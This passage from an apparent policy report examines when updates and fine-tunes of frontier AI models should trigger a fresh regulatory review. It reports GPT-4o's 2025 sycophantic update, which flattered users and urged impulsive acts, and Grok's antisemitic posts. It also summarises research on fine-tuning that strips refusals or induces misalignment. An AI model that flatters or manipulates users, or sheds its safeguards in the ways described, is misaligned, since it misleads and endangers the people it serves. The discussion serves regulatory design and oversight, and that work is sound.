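A clearance covers the model that the authority examined, but developers usually update their models soon afterwards. Requiring a review after every change would delay hundreds of harmless updates. If the law required a review only when the developer announced a new model, the developer could avoid review of almost any change by keeping the old name.

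### What can change after clearance

Further training changes a model's weights, though the model's name often stays the same. Most other updates don't change the weights. A developer can take just minutes to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The developer can also add tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, or let the model work longer before it answers. The extra time often helps the model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

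Safeguards can change too, sometimes in places a reviewer would not look. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5, launched in June 2026, hands risky questions to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger model, Fable 5's users could get more dangerous help even though Fable 5 itself had not changed. Other safeguards do change the model's weights. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic on hidden safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop rival models, one of which involves fine-tuning a small part of the model. A rule that treated every change of weights as a new release would therefore apply to some safeguards.

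Price looks like a purely commercial matter, but it determines how many attempts an attacker can afford. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, matches or beats Fable 5 on coding tasks at about half the cost per task. Suppose each attempt at some attack has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, and the attacker can afford 100 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

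1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, halving the price per attempt lets an attacker with a fixed budget make 200 attempts instead of 100. The chance of at least one success then rises from about 63% to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the true rise may be smaller.

Finally, the model's users and their purposes can change. A model that an authority cleared for professional programmers may need different safeguards in an app for schoolchildren.

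### Two updates that went wrong in 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on the night of Sunday 27 April, it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

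The update combined several changes, including training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The automated tests looked good, and the few users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it.

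A public authority would probably have missed the problem too. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among the checks that could block a launch, and officials worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons would have had even less reason to write one. The case is therefore weak support for holding back every update to a model's personality, but much stronger evidence that a reviewer has to test the finished model with all its changes, because testing each change separately can miss their combined effect.

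A badly written hold would also have delayed OpenAI's repairs, the Sunday edit and the Monday rollback, because both were changes to a live model. A developer should need no permission to go back to a version that the authority has already cleared. It should also be able to tighten a safeguard immediately and tell the authority within a day.

xAI's trouble with its chatbot Grok began on the night of 7 July 2025 with a change to the code behind Grok's account on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that the change unexpectedly brought back old instructions on how Grok should interpret people's posts. It stayed live for 16 hours. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said that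 the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

Four days later, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complicated that account by writing that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, according to Maginative. Both explanations may be partly right, since bad instructions can bring out behaviour that better training would have prevented. According to xAI, though, the weights did not change that night, so a rule covering only changes to weights would have missed the incident. A rule triggered by new model names would have sent officials to examine Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, the day after the posts, even though the version already in use had produced them.

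Nobody at xAI seems to have intended the July change. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls that in May, Grok had repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt. A developer can't seek a review of a change it doesn't know it is making. For live instructions, it would probably help more to require a second person's approval and a short automatic test before any edit takes effect than to impose a standstill.

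### Six possible triggers

A drafter has six plausible ways to decide when an update needs a fresh review. The table shows what each one measures, a harmless change that would trigger a review, and a worrying change that would not.

| Trigger | Measurement | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name or version | The developer's label | Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, identical to the 5 June preview | The April update to GPT-4o, which kept its name |
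| Added training compute | FLOP used since the last review, as an amount or a multiple | A long run that improves the model's Welsh | Grok's changed instructions, which needed no training |
| Measured capability gain | Scores on fixed tests of dangerous skills | A rise caused by a change in the test | A skill that nobody tests |
| Weakened safeguards | How often a fixed set of harmful requests and attacks succeeds | A filter that stops blocking chemistry homework | An unchanged filter on a much more capable model |
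| Wider access or new uses | Number of individuals with access, and a list of permitted uses | Switching a suspended model back on for the same customers | An update that gives existing users a dangerous skill |
| Elapsed time | Months since the last review | A model that nobody has changed | Grok's posts, which began and ended within a day |

The developer's own label for an update is simple to check but is the easiest trigger to avoid. If the trigger is added compute, the developer can calculate it before training starts and book a review in advance. But a small amount of well-chosen training can matter more than a large amount of ordinary training. Added compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for notifying the authority but, by itself, a poor reason to hold a model.

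A capability trigger fits the purpose of the review most closely, but it depends on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on a set of virology questions with images, which Anthropic had recently updated to suit newer models. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so the update reversed the order of two models that had not changed. Anthropic doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, and it is probably right, but either would have been enough to start a review under a rule with a threshold of 0.03. The authority should rerun the old model whenever the test changes, and should set a margin well above the usual variation between runs.

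An update can improve safeguards in one way and weaken them in another. Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, which is an improvement. But Fable 5.1 also lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 apparently did not. That helps both people repairing their own software and people attacking someone else's. An average over all requests could hide this change, so the law should treat the removal of any safeguard that the clearance relied on as a weakening, regardless of the average.

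A model may become easier to misuse after release even if nobody changes it, because users find new ways round safeguards and other companies build better tools. Periodic checks therefore make sense, and the developer need not suspend the service during them. Elapsed time still seems the crudest trigger for a review, since it applies whether or not the model has changed.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

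Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users, who at launch were certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Anthropic made one release on 1 September 2026 if "release" means releasing a set of weights, but at least three if it means opening a system to a group of users, because Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security. This product scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, and every business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it. Anthropic vets everyone who gets direct access to Mythos 5.1, but businesses that use the model only through Claude Security don't need that vetting. Instead, the product's design limits how they can use the model.

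A standstill would work best with one capability review and a separate clearance for each level of safeguards. A reviewer needs to find out only once what the weights can do. Anthropic took this approach, running most of its tests for chemical, biological and autonomy risks on Mythos 5.1 or on an earlier copy without trained refusals. But the strength of Fable 5.1's filters is no evidence about what a Mythos user could obtain, so the authority would have to test Fable's filters and the vetting of Mythos users separately.

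Separate clearances would also stop a developer from using the clearance for one release to put out the other. Anthropic could turn Fable 5.1 into something close to Mythos 5.1 by relaxing the safeguards, without changing its weights or its name. Separate clearances would also let the authority hold one release when only that one is unsafe. If it found a flaw in Fable 5.1's filters, it could let vetted biologists start using Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic fixed the public version.

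Developers adjust settings for individual customers, and nobody can review thousands of configurations, so the law should ignore most of them. A configuration should need its own clearance only if it relaxes a safeguard on which the existing clearance depends.

### What existing rules count as a change

California's SB 53 comes closest to a statutory test for frontier models. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The Act's text, in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not define this phrase. The Act requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

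The developer writes its own test for when a model has been "substantially modified". The Act obliges it to comply with its framework, so it can't ignore the test when a launch is urgent, but it can change the test if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports but need not have a framework, so "substantially modified" has no set meaning for them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have been more helpful to a UK drafter because its definition of a post-training modification included fine-tuning, new tools or data, the removal of safeguards and integration into other software.

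SB 53 is more exact about compute. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run and any later training that the developer applies to the model. A model that starts at 9 × 10²⁵ and then goes through three further rounds of 4 × 10²⁴ each reaches

9 × 10²⁵ + 3 × (4 × 10²⁴) = 1.02 × 10²⁶,

and becomes a frontier model in the third round. That calculation decides whether the Act covers the model. It does not decide which later updates need a new report.

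The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines take a broad view of what counts as the same model. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after launch, is part of the same model. (Changes by other companies face a different test, based on one third of the original compute.) This allows the EU's duties on documentation and risk to apply throughout a model's life. But it would badly weaken a standstill on "placing on the market", because a developer places each model on the market only once, so later versions of the same model would escape the restriction. If Anthropic made Fable 5.1 by further training Fable 5, it would not count as a new model. Anthropic calls it "a new large language model", but has not said whether it began with a new pre-training run.

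The EU's code of practice fills much of this gap for the companies that sign it. Each signatory writes a report for the Commission's AI Office explaining why a model's most serious risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, new uses and serious incidents. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the change on the market. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace that one within a month.

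This comes close to a standstill for updates, but the developer has to wait only until its own work is done, because the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report.

The code also has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. The developer must show that the new model creates no new ways of causing serious harm, that it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight tests, and that no known difference in its design or safeguards is likely to increase the risk. The developer can then skip the independent evaluation that the code normally requires. A UK authority could clear models quickly in the same way. The authority, rather than the developer, should choose the older model for comparison, because a developer would naturally pick its riskiest approved one.

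Section 9 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 already requires a service on which users share content to carry out a further risk assessment before it makes any "significant change" to its design or operation. The Act does not define the phrase, but Ofcom, which enforces the Act, advises that a change is likely to be significant if it alters the risks found in the last assessment, affects a substantial part of the user base, changes who the users are, or affects a vulnerable group such as children. These criteria work well for software in general, since a change to a filter or a recommendation system can matter as much as a new product.

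In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, and it asked whether X had reassessed the risks before making significant changes. But the provider first decides in private whether a change is significant, and it can go ahead once it has finished its own assessment. If it judges badly, the regulator may find out only after the change has caused harm. A standstill could use Ofcom's criteria for a significant change, but it would have to require developers to give notice before launch.

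Medical regulators deal with a similar problem by approving some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of medical software submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the likely effects on patients. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The UK's medicines regulator and its American and Canadian counterparts jointly published principles for such plans in 2023.

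A similar plan could let a frontier developer update a model's tone or knowledge every month if its scores on dangerous skills stay within a margin and its safeguards do not weaken. Developers would save time, and the authority could concentrate on larger changes. Such a plan is harder to write for a chatbot than for software that reads scans, because the software has one job and a measurable error rate, while people use a chatbot for tasks its developer never considered. GPT-4o's April update could have met the terms of an approved plan because nobody had included a test for sycophancy. Developers should still send the authority a notice of every update under the plan, with the test results, and the authority should be able to suspend the plan after an incident.

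### What the developers count

Anthropic once had a numerical rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. The company defined this as at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing with improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. It used calendar time for the second threshold because it had no good way to measure those improvements. A senior official at the company could also order an assessment at any time.

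Anthropic's current policy relies more on judgement. The company publishes a system card with every model, explaining how that model changes its last overall risk assessment. That assessment covers all of the company's models and appears in a separate risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests, in a note on how regulation might work, that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new one for each release.

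This arrangement has considerable advantages. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, after the date covered by the August risk report, and its system card dealt with the difference. There, Anthropic said it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model "low rather than very low", partly because of the summer's incidents. But Anthropic lets itself skip expensive tests for models that don't advance the frontier, and it decides which models those are. An authority could adopt the timetable of full and short reviews without leaving that decision to the developer.

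The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous capability for which the company has no suitable safeguards. Its examples include publishing the weights, allowing customers to fine-tune the model, adding significant features, and making a small update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. This covers more kinds of change than Anthropic's old rule did, but a developer can discover that an update is unexpectedly capable only by testing it first. Under this framework, OpenAI would have had no reason to stop the April GPT-4o update.

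In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By early 2025 Google had dropped these numbers and instead intended to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule | Who decides whether a change is large enough |
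|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | A system card with each model, and a full risk report every three to six months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | | New or changed deployments that existing safeguards may not cover (2025) | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Regular tests, and tests after a possible exceptional gain (2025) | Google |

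Two developers abandoned numerical triggers, and they had practical reasons, because effective compute is hard to calculate and a fine-tune can add a skill with very little compute. But a company also gains freedom when it replaces a number with its own judgement, so their decision doesn't prove that numbers don't work. A public authority has less reason than the company to trust that judgement, and more reason to keep at least one trigger that an outsider can check.

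### Counting Anthropic's 2026 releases

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how much work each trigger would create. Suppose that a UK authority had reviewed Opus 4.6 when it came out in early February. Up to Sonnet 5.5 in late September, Anthropic then launched at least ten models or pairs of models:

- Sonnet 4.6, also in February
- Mythos Preview on 7 April, for selected organisations only
- Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both by early June
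- Fable 5 with Mythos 5 on 9 June
- Opus 5 in July, and Sonnet 5 by the end of August
- Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September
- Opus 5.5 on 22 September, followed by Sonnet 5.5

The next table shows how many reviews each trigger would have started after the Opus 4.6 review. "At least" means unpublished information could raise the number.

| Trigger | Reviews | Reason | What outsiders cannot see |
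|---|---|---|---|
| New name or version | 10, or 12 if each name in a pair counts | Every launch had a new name | Updates that kept an old name |
| Added training compute | No answer | | The compute used for each model |
| Measured capability gain | At least 2, on cybersecurity alone | Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5.1 in September | How every model scores on one fixed set of tests |
| Weakened safeguards | At least 2 | Mythos 5 lifted some safeguards in June, and Fable 5.1 allowed searches for vulnerabilities in September | Changes to filters between launches |
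| Wider access or new uses | At least 3 | The expansion of Mythos Preview on 2 June, general access to a Mythos-level model on 9 June, and Claude Security's use of Mythos 5.1 in September | How many individuals gained access each time |
| Elapsed time, every six months | 1 | August, six months after Opus 4.6 | |

A review for every new name would overwhelm the authority. If each review took two months, ten reviews in about eight months would require 20 months of work, or an average of two and a half reviews running at once for one company. Opus 5.5 arrived 21 days after Fable 5.1, so the authority would still have been reviewing Fable 5.1 when Opus 5.5 was ready. Much of the work would have been on smaller models less capable than Mythos.

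The triggers for capability, safeguards and access overlap. Together they would have started at least four reviews, on 7 April, 2 June, 9 June and 1 September. On 2 June, Anthropic only widened access to an existing model. No list of model launches includes that change, and a rule based on names or compute would not have triggered a review.

Four is a minimum, because Opus 5.5 might well have added another, depending on the tests and the margin used. The capability count also varies by subject. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be its strongest model in cybersecurity, but the biologists who had tried both models rated its help no better than Mythos 5's. A sensible review in September would have focused on hacking and done much less on biology. An authority with access to the developer's test results could make that choice, but an outsider has to rely on what the company publishes.

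### Small steps and a cumulative baseline

A developer can avoid any threshold by dividing a large change into small ones. Suppose that a review starts when a new version has at least four times the effective compute of the version before it. A developer releases six updates, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the last. No single update comes anywhere near the threshold, but together they reach

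1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8

times the original. The developer need not intend to cheat. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and frequent small updates are an ordinary way to run an online service.

A cumulative baseline fixes this by comparing each version with the last one the authority reviewed. In the example, the fifth update is at 3.7 times the baseline and the sixth is at 4.8, so the sixth needs a review. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked this way. SB 53 is unclear about which version is the baseline, because the "existing frontier model" that a developer modifies could be the version in its last transparency report or the one it launched last week.

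To use a cumulative baseline, the authority has to keep the reviewed version available so that it can run new tests on it. It also needs one baseline for each level of safeguards, since comparing a new Fable with the last Mythos could hide a relaxation of the public filters. Small changes can add up across several measures without exceeding the limit on any of them. A model might become slightly more capable, gain a new tool and lose part of a filter, all in one month. No formula will weigh those changes against each other reliably, so somebody at the authority must be able to consider them together and ask for a review.

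A clause might read:

> A developer must obtain a new clearance before it releases a changed model, or a cleared model on changed terms, if, compared with what the authority last reviewed: (a) the model's score on a test named in the clearance has risen by more than the permitted margin; (b) the developer has removed or relaxed a safeguard the clearance relied on; (c) the model is available to people, or for uses, that the clearance did not cover; or (d) the authority has decided, within five working days of receiving notice of the change, that the combined changes need a review. A developer may return to a cleared version, or make an urgent change that only strengthens a safeguard, if it tells the authority within 24 hours.

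Paragraph (d) depends on the developer sending a short notice for every change to the weights, tools, standing instructions or safeguards, unless an approved change plan already covers it. Five days' notice would be a burden for a company that edits its prompts daily, so change plans for routine work would have to be easy to get. The clause would not have prevented Grok's behaviour in July 2025, because nobody at xAI would have sent a notice. It would have given an authority a chance to stop the GPT-4o update, but the authority would probably have had no reason to do so.

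During a review, the hold should apply only to the new version or the new terms. The cleared version can stay in use, as GPT-4o's earlier version could have done, so customers keep their existing service and wait a few weeks for the improvement. A hold on an update is therefore much less disruptive than a hold on a first launch. The developer should not be allowed to withdraw the old version during the review unless it has a safety reason, because it could otherwise pressure the authority by leaving customers without a service. If the review uncovers a fault that the old version shares, the authority will need a separate power to restrict a model already in use.

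## Products and fine-tunes built on an existing model

Thousands of companies build products on frontier models or retrain models made by others. A standstill therefore has to specify whether it applies to the model or to the system around it, and which company it binds when several are involved.

### Deep research and o3

Deep research is an OpenAI product that answers questions by working through large numbers of web pages, images and PDFs. OpenAI launched it for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on 2 February 2025, according to *deep research のご紹介* (2025), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. It ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which describes the safety tests, on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. OpenAI released o3 itself on 16 April, along with that model's system card (OpenAI, 2025), 73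 days after paying customers got access to the early version.

OpenAI says it tested deep research before launching it. It rated the product "Medium" in all four of its risk categories (weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy), which was the highest rating its policy then allowed for deployment. An authority would have wanted to see the tests before the launch.

A hold on releasing "a frontier model" might well not have covered deep research. Customers could not choose o3 by name, download it or build software on it, so OpenAI could have argued that it had launched a feature and that o3 was still unreleased. OpenAI had no such rule to avoid, but a developer that wanted to avoid a review could put every new model inside a product first.

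The EU's approach to models inside a developer's own systems would close this gap. Under that approach, set out in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the launch of deep research would have counted as a release of the early o3.

### Why a hold on products would catch too much

A drafter could close the gap by applying the hold to products instead, but this would catch almost everything that companies build on a cleared model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose AI system. The tool sends a job description, a batch of CVs and a standard set of instructions through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist, without changing the model. The tool may discriminate against some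 applicants, but officials who test models for hacking and pathogen design are the wrong people to check for that.

It is also hard to say when a change to a product makes it a new one. Since its launch, deep research has become available to free users and gained a visual browser and the ability to connect to other apps. Each of these changes might or might not count as a new product.

The hold should therefore apply to the model, and the law should treat a product as one way of giving people access to it. Parliament could write:

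> A developer releases a model when it lets anyone outside the company use any version of the model, alone or inside a product, even if the user cannot tell which model the product uses. A person who builds a product on a cleared model does not release the model unless the product removes or relaxes a safeguard that the clearance relied on.

The first sentence would have covered deep research, and the second leaves the recruiting tool unrestricted. The exemptions for testers and selected users would still apply.

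Some risks come from how systems interact, and a hold on models will not address them. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients on the ward. The ward system sets its alarms using the first system's score. If the first supplier recalibrates its software, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the ward system. The hospital and the medical regulator are better placed to find this fault than an authority that reviews frontier models.

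### Who knows, who can stop it and who should notify

Once other companies are involved, the one that knows about a change may be unable to stop it. The table takes four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who knows of the change | Who can stop it | Who should notify the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company resells access to a model | The developer and the cloud company | Either of them | The developer, before the cloud company's first customer gets access |
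| An app sends requests through an API | The app's maker; the developer sees the requests but may not know their purpose | The maker, by withdrawing the app, or the developer, by closing the account | Nobody, unless the developer relaxes a safeguard for the app |
| A bank fine-tunes a model through an API | The bank, which chooses the data, and the developer, which runs the training | Either of them | The developer, if the change goes beyond its clearance |
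| A firm fine-tunes downloaded weights | The firm | The firm, until it shares the result | The firm, if the change goes beyond the original clearance |

The cloud company needs a small duty of its own not to open access to a model it knows is on hold. Otherwise, a developer could hand a model to a reseller and blame the reseller for the launch. A public register of cleared models would let the reseller check.

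The app's maker can usually rely on the developer to get the model cleared. CERRE gives the example of a supplier that replaces the model inside a recruiting tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. If the hold binds the developer, the supplier can switch only to a version that the authority has already cleared. The employer still needs to know about the switch, but that is a matter for its contract and employment law.

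The bank's case is harder because the bank and the developer each know only part of what is happening. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may help decide who has modified a model. The developer keeps the weights when a customer fine-tunes through an API, so the developer should make the notification. It should also test the fine-tuned model instead of only reading the bank's data. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions. The method got past the inspection of the training data and the filters on the model's questions and answers.

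A firm with downloaded weights can test its own version thoroughly, which the bank cannot. But the firm may be the only one that knows the version exists. The law should restrict publishing the modified model or selling access to it, since an authority is unlikely to discover a fine-tune run on a private machine.

### The Commission's one-third rule

The EU had to decide when a downstream modifier (someone other than the original developer who alters a model) takes on a developer's duties. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Commission offers a simple indicator, which is whether the modifier used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For a model trained with 9 ×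 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is

9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That much computing would take a thousand Nvidia H100 chips nearly two years at the speed the Commission assumes for the chip in its examples.

The line depends on the size of the original for a reason. The Commission gives a formula for estimating the training compute of many language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. When a modifier retrains all of the same parameters, the parameter count cancels out, and the test becomes whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. A fixed compute threshold would have been stricter on a change to a large model than on the same change to a small one.

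Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces it with a legal threshold. The cutoff is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

In the example above, the fallback is nine times stricter than the ordinary rule. A firm that used 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model would exceed the limit only if it did not know how much compute was used to train the original. A developer could therefore subject firms that build on its model to the stricter limit by withholding that figure. A UK authority could avoid this by stating the limit in each clearance, because it would have learned the original compute during its review.

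A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission, assess the new version's risks and reduce them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers take on these duties only in "exceptional circumstances". Few modifications may currently be large enough to cross the threshold, according to the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding.

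The Commission's method of counting compute also leaves a gap for distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate the answers of another, often a stronger one. A modifier need not count the compute that went into the stronger model, so it could pass on skills that took much more compute to develop and stay far below the threshold.

### SB 1047's fixed threshold

California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The operations threshold happens to match the EU line in the worked example, although SB 1047 would have covered an original model only above 10²⁶ operations.

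The gap between the two thresholds widens as models grow. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the EU threshold would be 10²⁷ FLOP, while California's would still be 3 × 10²⁵, or 1% of the original. A fixed threshold therefore covers proportionally smaller changes to larger models, which probably matter most.

Under the July 2024 version of SB 1047, copies fine-tuned below the fine-tuning threshold remained derivatives of the covered model, according to the law firm Foley (2024). The bill's ban on making a model available when it posed an unreasonable risk also applied to derivatives. The bill therefore still covered small fine-tunes, whereas under the one-third rule a small fine-tune brings no new duties for the person who made it. The drawback is that a developer that had published its weights might have had to plan for modifications by strangers it could not control.

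### What a small fine-tune can do

A fine-tune far below either threshold can drastically change a model's behaviour. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it misbehave on many unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI enslaving humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none.

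When the researchers changed the exercises so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the effect disappeared, even though the code was the same. A reviewer who looked only for dangerous material in the answers could not have told the two sets of exercises apart. This is another reason for a developer to test the models its customers have fine-tuned.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a larger effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest only partly repaired it, lowering the misaligned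 rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

Training of this kind takes very little compute. For 6,000 examples of about 500 tokens each, the Commission's formula gives a 70-billion-parameter model

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Even the lowest of the Commission's fallback lines is more than 25,000 times higher.

Small changes can also improve a model's skills. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools. Most improved performance on a benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If the compute was proportional to the cost, a fine-tune of the model in the worked example would use less than 9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the amount that would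 make the modifier a provider.

These findings are strong evidence against using compute alone, but weaker evidence that every fine-tune is dangerous enough to hold. A chatbot that gives reckless financial advice may hurt its users, but it has not learned to attack a power network. The benchmark gains apply to particular tasks and may not extend to the skills an authority worries about. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss hostile training, its refusals nearly vanished but its dangerous skills improved much less. Williams and colleagues also found verified cases of real harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they note that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

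### Reviewing the original with its modifications in mind

A standstill should not require a review of every fine-tune, because that would be impractical. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If one in a thousand needed a two-month review, that would be 900 reviews, or 150 years of work for one team. Many of those who modify models are individuals or start-ups that could not wait for a review, and some would ignore the law.

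The authority can instead review the original model once and consider what other people are likely to do with it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the reviewer would test what customers could achieve with the fine-tuning and tools the developer plans to offer. If the weights are published, the reviewer has to assume that whoever modifies them is accountable to no one. In both cases, the authority should require a margin below its limit, which Williams and colleagues call a buffer. If the limit on a test of hacking skill is 60 points and the most effective modification the authority tries adds 12, the original model should score no more than 48.

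The clearance would then state which modifications it covers. A developer might have to refuse, or check more closely, any fine-tune through its API above a set amount of compute. Williams and colleagues give 10% of the original compute as an example, which would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the worked case. They also suggest vetting customers before letting them make large changes, and cutting off anyone who trains a model on material about chemical or biological weapons. The bank could fine-tune within those limits as often as it liked without notifying the authority.

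Reviewers may get better at predicting what fine-tuning will do. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow training was much greater on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity on the test questions before that training could predict its alignment scores afterwards. If this works for other models and kinds of training, a reviewer could look for weak points without running every possible fine-tune. The result is early, and no authority should rely on it yet.

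Reviewing only the original model has drawbacks. Neither the developer nor the authority can foresee every modification, and a developer that fears losing its clearance may forbid useful ones. The authority would also have no direct power over a modifier who does something dangerous. Williams and colleagues conclude that rules for the original developers will be necessary, and that duties on modifiers may be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

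A standstill could add a narrow duty for those cases:

> A person who modifies a cleared model must not release the result without a new clearance if the modification (a) used more compute than the clearance allows; (b) trained the model in a skill the clearance lists as dangerous; or (c) removed a safeguard the clearance relied on.

This duty should fall on the developer when a fine-tune is made through an API. Paragraph (b) would cover a firm that retrains a downloaded model on virology data and sells the result, however little compute it used. Paragraph (c) should rarely apply to published weights. If a reviewer has already tested the weights with their refusals removed, the review will not have relied on those refusals, so the many hobbyists who publish "uncensored" versions would not each need a new review.

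The duty will mainly influence companies that have a reputation and customers to lose. Someone who secretly retrains a downloaded model and posts it anonymously will not notify anyone, so the authority has to plan for this before it allows the original weights to be released.

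## What makes a release a UK release

Most of the developers a standstill would need to bind are outside the UK. Smith objected to the October clause partly because Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Parliament can make rules for foreign companies, but courts presume that an Act applies only within the UK unless Parliament indicates otherwise. A standstill law therefore has to state what connects a launch to the UK. Kidron's phrase "made available within the United Kingdom" is a start, but it doesn't settle whether a model is available in the UK when the only seller is a reseller in Texas.

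### Five possible links

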